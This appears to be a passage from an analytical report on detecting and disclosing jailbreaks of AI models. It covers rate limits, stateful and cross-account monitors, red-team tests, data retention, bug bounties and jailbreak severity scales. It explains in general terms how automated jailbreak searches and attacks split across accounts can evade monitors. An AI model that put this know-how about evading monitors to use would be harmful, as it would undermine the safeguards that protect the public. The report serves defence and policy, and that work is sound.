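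Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given period, slow a search. With a cap of 1,000 requests a day, one account would need 660 days to complete the search. But a business that uses the model to process documents may send 1,000 requests in an hour, so a cap low enough to hinder a search would shut out many paying customers. Limiting an account only after repeated blocks doesn't affect most of these customers, but it still hinders security testers, whose requests are also blocked repeatedly.

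An attacker who spreads a search across several accounts is harder to detect, but a developer can partly offset this by linking accounts that share payment details or a network address. Colleagues at a company and students at a university may share these too, so a developer that banned every account linked to an attacker would sometimes ban a whole department.

The developer can also monitor the total number of blocks. The service in the earlier example had 10 million exchanges and 5,000 blocks a day. A search sending one query a second, with one in ten blocked, would add 8,640 blocks a day and so more than double the total, however many accounts it used. On most days, chance alone would move the total by no more than about 140 either way. Real traffic varies much more, since a news story about an outbreak or an update to the classifier can also cause a jump. A sudden rise is therefore a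 reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show which accounts to ban.

### What image recognition taught

Researchers studied this problem in image recognition before chat assistants existed. An attacker with black-box access to an image classifier uses a program to submit many slightly different versions of a picture until it finds a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a "stateful" defence, in which the classifier's owner keeps a history of queries and looks for these near-copies.

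For each new query x, their detector finds the k most similar queries in its history, x₁ to xₖ, and calculates the average distance to them:

D(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ d(x, xᵢ)

If D(x) falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query, and the owner can block the account. With k = 3 and a threshold of 0.25, the detector would flag a query with distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2, but not one with distances of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day. The actual rate could differ, because real users don't send requests in random order.

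*Blacklight* (2020), which introduced a later defence, criticised this design on practical grounds. The design's developers had tested it only on small image collections, because the component that measures similarity was complex to train. To save computation, the detector also cleared its history after each detection, so it caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could carry on. Blacklight initially reduced the success rate of the strongest black-box attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

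The success didn't last once attackers took the defence into account. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) concludes that comparing individual queries is unreliable because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar and attacks that adapt to the defence can evade it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives security-camera footage as an example of similar harmless queries, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. It also notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks that defeat Blacklight, and that defences tied to a single account fail against an attacker with several.

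The same paper also describes boundary detection, which flags accounts that send many queries that score close to the classifier's decision threshold. The developer has an advantage here because it can see the scores even if it hides them from users. But an attacker who can produce such queries may already be close to success. Biologists and security testers who use a language model would probably send many borderline requests too.

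Near-identical text is at least as common as near-identical pictures. A hospital's software might send the same instructions with each of 10,000 patient letters, and a class might paste in the same homework question. Similarity is therefore more useful as evidence of a search when the requests are also suspicious.

### Tests on language-model traffic

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, combined similarity and suspicion in a monitor for coding assistants. They were mainly concerned with attackers who divide a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a separate account. An ordinary monitor caught such attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds. Their own monitor handles each new request in four steps:

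1. An ordinary monitor scores the request for suspiciousness.
2. Another model turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system assigns the request to the nearest cluster of similar requests from all users. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, and the system adds up their scores.
4. If the total passes a threshold, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse.

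Several moderately suspicious requests from different accounts can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. Clustering reduces the computation needed. In a hypothetical system with a million stored transcripts in 10,000 clusters, each request would require 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. The delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic because the system rarely ran the computationally intensive fourth step.

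The researchers hid 50 attacks in simulated traffic and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
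| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped, and in one set-up it cut the number of harmful steps before detection from about 37 to 25. But refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations is far too many for a public service. That rate is about 29 times Anthropic's 0.05%, although Anthropic counted queries rather than conversations. Dangerous traffic is also much rarer in practice than one conversation in 100, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

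Six red teamers with a full view of the monitor attacked it for two months, producing more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. The monitor was designed to detect divided tasks, but it unexpectedly caught standard jailbreaks too, because the red teamers reused variants of the same attack in different sessions, even after switching user names. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, while more activity within a single conversation helped only up to a point. The exercise also exposed weaknesses. For example, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers used these findings to improve the design, but say that it does not solve the problem and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

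This is encouraging, because a search program reuses its own earlier attempts even more than a person does. However, the test's definition of "caught" suits a cyberattack split across requests much better than it suits a search. A refusal may interrupt a cyberattack, but a search program is designed to keep going when most of its attempts fail. To stop it, the developer has to recognise that the requests form a series and cut off the accounts sending them. The study didn't measure how quickly the monitor would lead to that.

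Another approach tests a whole batch of traffic at once. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, which cites UK AISI's result as its motivation, compares the model's internal activations on a batch of incoming prompts with its activations on prompts known to be free of attacks. The two-sample test checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Because it needs only harmless examples, it could in principle detect a kind of attack that nobody has seen before. But in the example above, the search makes up less than 1% of the day's traffic, so the batch as a whole looks nearly normal. The test detected attacks significantly better than standard methods on a public jailbreak dataset, which is easier than detecting them in the traffic of a working service.

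A developer can also look for the finished jailbreak instead of the search that produced it. The monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests whether inputs from the traffic can get models to respond to requests already known to be harmful. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.3% for a classifier retrained weekly, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the classifier had overlooked. Detecting finished jailbreaks limits how long they stay useful, but it happens only after the search has succeeded.

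No published test appears to measure how well any of these defences stops an automated search for jailbreaks on a live service, though developers may have run such tests privately. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from the defence, and Brown and colleagues used simulated traffic and human red teamers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026) has one track for harmful tasks split into parts and another for planted instructions, but neither covers automated searches. A direct test would run an approved search on ordinary accounts with enforcement switched on. It would report how many queries and accounts the search used before the developer stopped it, and how many harmless accounts the same settings would have banned.

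### What the companies monitor

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they look for patterns across requests, but neither has published a detection rate for searches. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as a layer behind Astra's refusals and classifiers, and says it improved the safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. Under its general enforcement policy, OpenAI considers past and repeated violations, and users can appeal. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, an OpenAI post reproduced by The AI Brief, the company may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones.

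To detect a search across many requests, the developer has to store something about each one. Counting blocked requests takes only the account, the time and the classifier's decision, but comparing requests for similarity or reviewing them together takes the text or some representation of it. Many business customers chose zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has replied. Most of the methods above can't be used for those customers.

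Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has stored prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when a program sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. At one query a second, UK AISI's entire search would fit within the 30 days.

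Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can examine flagged conversations, and a log that they can't alter records each access. But according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. A user flagged by mistake can therefore lose privacy as well as a good answer, and the biologists and security testers whom classifiers flag most often face the greatest risk.

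Business customers objected to the 30-day retention rule. Anthropic says they generally understood its security value, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to work with. Banks and law firms hold information that outsiders are not allowed to see, and each additional company that stores it means new contracts and audits. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) describes Anthropic's September announcement of an alternative as a retreat after this pushback. The title overstates the change, because the rule was still the default in November, when Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their internal applications. Classifiers and enforcement still apply to that traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw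 the option in response to misuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to monitor patterns across requests without letting their staff see the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August, citing attackers who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system, with a phased introduction from the autumn. The table shows the arrangements for business customers in late November 2026.

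| | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Default storage | Prompts and outputs for 30 days | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include prompts and answers |
| Storage in the private system | Customer's own cloud account | Customer's own storage, or OpenAI's with keys the customer controls |
| Who receives an alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only its category and severity |
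| Who reviews the text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may choose to share it with OpenAI |

Help Net Security lists Private Safety Processing among the safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It may then keep and review the requests its classifiers flag.

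These systems reduce the conflict with privacy but don't remove it. Software has to read the requests to compare them, wherever they are stored, so customers must still trust the developer's program even if no employee sees the text. Storing each customer's data separately may also make it harder to detect a search spread across several customers, and neither company's announcement explains how its system would compare requests stored in different places.

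The two designs would also handle a search differently. OpenAI's design lets the company see the category and severity of an alert and act against the account. Anthropic's sends the flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. That works well if a thief is using a bank's stolen login, because the bank wants to know. If the customer is running the search, the alert goes to the attacker, and the developer has to rely on its classifiers and other enforcement systems to detect the search.

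## Reporting, rating and repairing jailbreaks

Monitoring can alert a developer to a search for jailbreaks while it is still running. A developer may also hear of a jailbreak from the person who found it, if that person wants it repaired and knows whom to tell. AI developers have adopted only parts of coordinated disclosure, the process software companies have used for decades to handle security flaws. In that process, the finder reports the flaw privately, keeps quiet for a few months while the company repairs it (an embargo), and then publishes.

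### From report to repair

When everything works, a report leads to a repair in six steps:

1. The finder privately sends the developer the inputs, the answers and the model's version.
2. The developer's staff reproduce the result.
3. They rate its severity, which determines how urgently they work on it.
4. They repair the safeguards, often by retraining the classifier on variants of the attack.
5. The finder or another tester checks the repair, using variants that the developer hasn't seen.
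6. The finder publishes as much as is safe.

Jailbreaks are harder to reproduce than most software flaws, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time and developers keep changing their safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak works on 30% of independent attempts. A developer who tries it three times has a 34% chance of seeing only failures, and may dismiss a real finding. With ten tries, the chance is about 3%. A useful report therefore includes the number of attempts and how many succeeded.

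If the finding is an automated search, the developer has to reproduce a whole program, which took several weeks for AISI's search against biology classifiers.

The retest doesn't always happen. For example, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking OpenAI's final repair of GPT-5.5.

### Bug bounties and other channels

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both writers test safeguards and would benefit from better reporting channels, but they quote the companies' own terms.

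| Programme, August 2026 | Who can report | Reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN weapons | Accepted applicants | Bounty | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI, CBRN weapons | Accepted applicants | Bounty | Nothing without consent; the agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The findings, once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic |

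Both CBRN programmes require a non-disclosure agreement, and participants can't see the rubric the company uses to grade their reports. Anthropic has published the bounty results that helped it compare its classifier designs, but under such agreements outsiders learn only what the company decides to release.

Anthropic runs its cyber programme through HackerOne and lets participants also report a jailbreak to other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the government forced Fable 5 offline, and want Anthropic to offer the same terms for biology. Publishing a biology finding may be more dangerous, which is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, but a much weaker reason never to disclose that a flaw existed after it has been repaired.

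Pay matters too. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Yet its more open programme pays nothing. When OpenAI launched a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the non-disclosure agreement, and one who was interested in the subject said signing it was a lot to ask. We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled testers the agreement keeps away.

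Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but the CBRN agreements don't clearly allow whoever finds one to warn the other affected companies. Developers can partly make up for this by warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists jailbreaks among the weaknesses covered by its information sharing (*FMF Information Sharing*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to reveal how much they use this channel.

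Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. Google says that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe with these buttons, but can't describe the technique that produced it or find out whether anyone has acted on the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiments on rapid retraining support this claim for attacks that resemble the examples, but support Google's caution for altered attacks. Developers still need to know which attacks work now, even if the underlying weakness takes years to fix.

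SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automatic reply.

Legal risk may discourage both researchers and developers. Trying to get dangerous answers from a model breaks the developers' usage policies, and a company's promise not to take legal action against security researchers may not apply if its programme excludes jailbreaks. Developers may fear that a record of a known flaw would later help victims prove negligence. As evidence that liability worries developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm from AI, though it later withdrew its support. OpenAI's support for the bill doesn't show that any company has ignored a report for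 legal reasons.

### Anthropic's severity scale

During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government had no shared measure of how serious Amazon's finding was. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July that Anthropic had published a draft scale to help companies and governments discuss jailbreak risks. Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

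The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or for help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
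- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the multiple were five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one, so an average of CJS levels would mean little.

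If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational, however broad or easy to use the jailbreak is. Output quality also affects the score. A technique that reports 100 supposed software flaws, of which three are real, scores lower if an expert has to pick out the three. An attacker with a program that tests each flaw automatically would need less expert help, so the same output could deserve a higher score as such programs improve.

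Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to block the technique or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another open flaw.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the gain would be zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

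A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a developer with a backlog of unrepaired jailbreaks would have to re-rate them periodically. A level can fall because the danger has fallen, as with Log4Shell, which defenders have had years to repair. But capability gain also drops when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even if defenders are no better prepared. The lower rating then means only that one developer's repair would achieve less, since attackers could use the other model. If every developer reasoned like this, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason to delay repairs.

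The scale would not have settled the argument over Fable 5 either. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests a capability gain of zero, but the score would have been higher if the technique had also worked on harder tasks.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum wants a standard that works across companies. The Forum will take comments until 21 December and advises against relying on this version in the meantime. Kumari reports that it will also test the framework on different jailbreaks.

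The framework scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood together determine a final rating from low to critical.

Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating. If the scores were simply added, a jailbreak that scored 1 for capability gain and 3 for everything else would total 10, the same as one that scored 3 for gain and scope and 2 for deployment and discovery. The first is easy to use but offers attackers little that is new, so it should not rank as high as the second. In Anthropic's draft, by contrast, capability gain overrides the other axes only when it is zero, and is otherwise added to the other three scores.

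| | Cyber Jailbreak Severity, draft | Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero capability gain | Informational; scoring stops | No gain over existing tools; ordinary policies and software ratings apply |
| Top capability gain | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Zero breadth or scope | Works on one vulnerability | Works for one action or target |
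| Very hard to discover | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Final rating | Informational to critical, with discretion to raise it | Low to critical |

The Forum gives the top score for scope to a jailbreak that works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, and the top score for deployment to one that lets a novice automate an attack with little effort. Tom's Hardware uses attacks that flood a website with traffic as an example of zero capability gain. Criminals already sell such attacks, and less protected models can help with them, so a jailbreak that only helps with the same attacks adds nothing. A jailbreak that enabled a stronger attack than those for sale would score higher.

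The two schemes are so similar that the choice between them matters less than how assessors apply them. They differ mainly at the top of the capability-gain scale. The Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model unprotected, which testers can measure by running both on the same tasks. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, which appeared to leave its offensive skills intact, would probably score 3 on the Forum's scale. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, which is a better guide to the harm an attacker could do but takes more judgement to score.

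A bounty operator measures something else again. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

score = 10 × (0.25 · V + 0.15 · M + 0.3 · R + 0.3 · F)

where V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which a user can adapt the technique, and F the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak with V = 0.6, M = 0.7, R = 0.667 and F = 0.8 scores 6.95. One that worked perfectly on every subject, but on only one of five companies and one of ten models, would score 6.65, even if that model were the most dangerous in the world. The formula suits a bounty operator that wants to reward techniques affecting many products. It has no term for capability gain, so it can't tell a government how much a jailbreak would help an attacker.

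### Developers as their own judges

A developer that rates flaws in its own product has a reason to rate them low. Companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attack, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute the severity and set their own timetables for repairs. A developer knows its system best, and finders sometimes exaggerate, but when the rubric is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has underrated a flaw or the finder has overstated it.

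Publishing a rubric helps because other experts can apply it to the same finding. Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level helps less than it seems to, because an assessor who wants a low level can give low scores on the four axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.

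Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that a scale owned by the companies being rated will have the same credibility problem as software vendors scoring their own flaws. The article is about Anthropic's draft, but the objection also applies to the Forum, whose members build the models. A shared scale makes it harder for one company to bend the rules, though the Forum's members may all prefer lenient ones. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit, to run the scale. The article's author isn't neutral either, because he is a founding member of OWASP's competing scoring project.

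Resilient Cyber also objects that a score without context can mislead. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. CVSS had a similar weakness, since its scores didn't account for whether anybody was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies. A company that gives a model access to its own systems likewise has to consider both a jailbreak's severity level and what an attacker could reach through the model.

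Grading would be more independent if developers did not do it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them with outside specialists, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and set an embargo. Participating developers would fund the rewards. The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has coordinated repairs of ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to take part.

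### What testers should publish

AISI described its automated search in general terms but withheld the code and the attack strings. The main argument for withholding them is that the usual embargo doesn't work well for a search method. Once a company has repaired an ordinary software flaw, publishing the details does little harm to customers who have installed the repair. But an attacker can run a search method again on a repaired classifier, so publishing the code may never become safe. Defenders don't need the code to follow AISI's most useful advice, which is to monitor traffic across many requests.

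Withholding the code has drawbacks, however. A developer that AISI isn't working with can't run the search on its own classifier. Academics who design monitoring defences can't test them against it, which may be one reason nobody appears to have published such a test. Outsiders also have to trust AISI and the two companies about the results. And secrecy only delays attackers, because a capable one may develop a similar method, perhaps with help from the published description.

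AISI could reduce these drawbacks by lending the tool to vetted developers and researchers, or by running it for them. The case against publishing the code seems stronger than the case for it, at least until developers can show that monitoring stops the search on ordinary accounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise secrecy, but they would still keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay.

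Publication also changes how severe a jailbreak is. If the CJS scale covered biology, AISI's search would score 0 for discoverability while it stayed private, because it took months of specialist work. If somebody posted a working version, the score would rise to the maximum even though the classifier hadn't changed. Severity levels can therefore help a developer decide what to repair first, but they are a poor way to compare the strength of two companies' safeguards.

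Other facts are much less risky to disclose. A tester can report what access they had, how many queries and hours they used, how they graded the answers, and when the developer received the report and blocked the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to repair them. Customers and governments could then see which developers act on reports, and attackers would learn almost nothing about how to find new jailbreaks.
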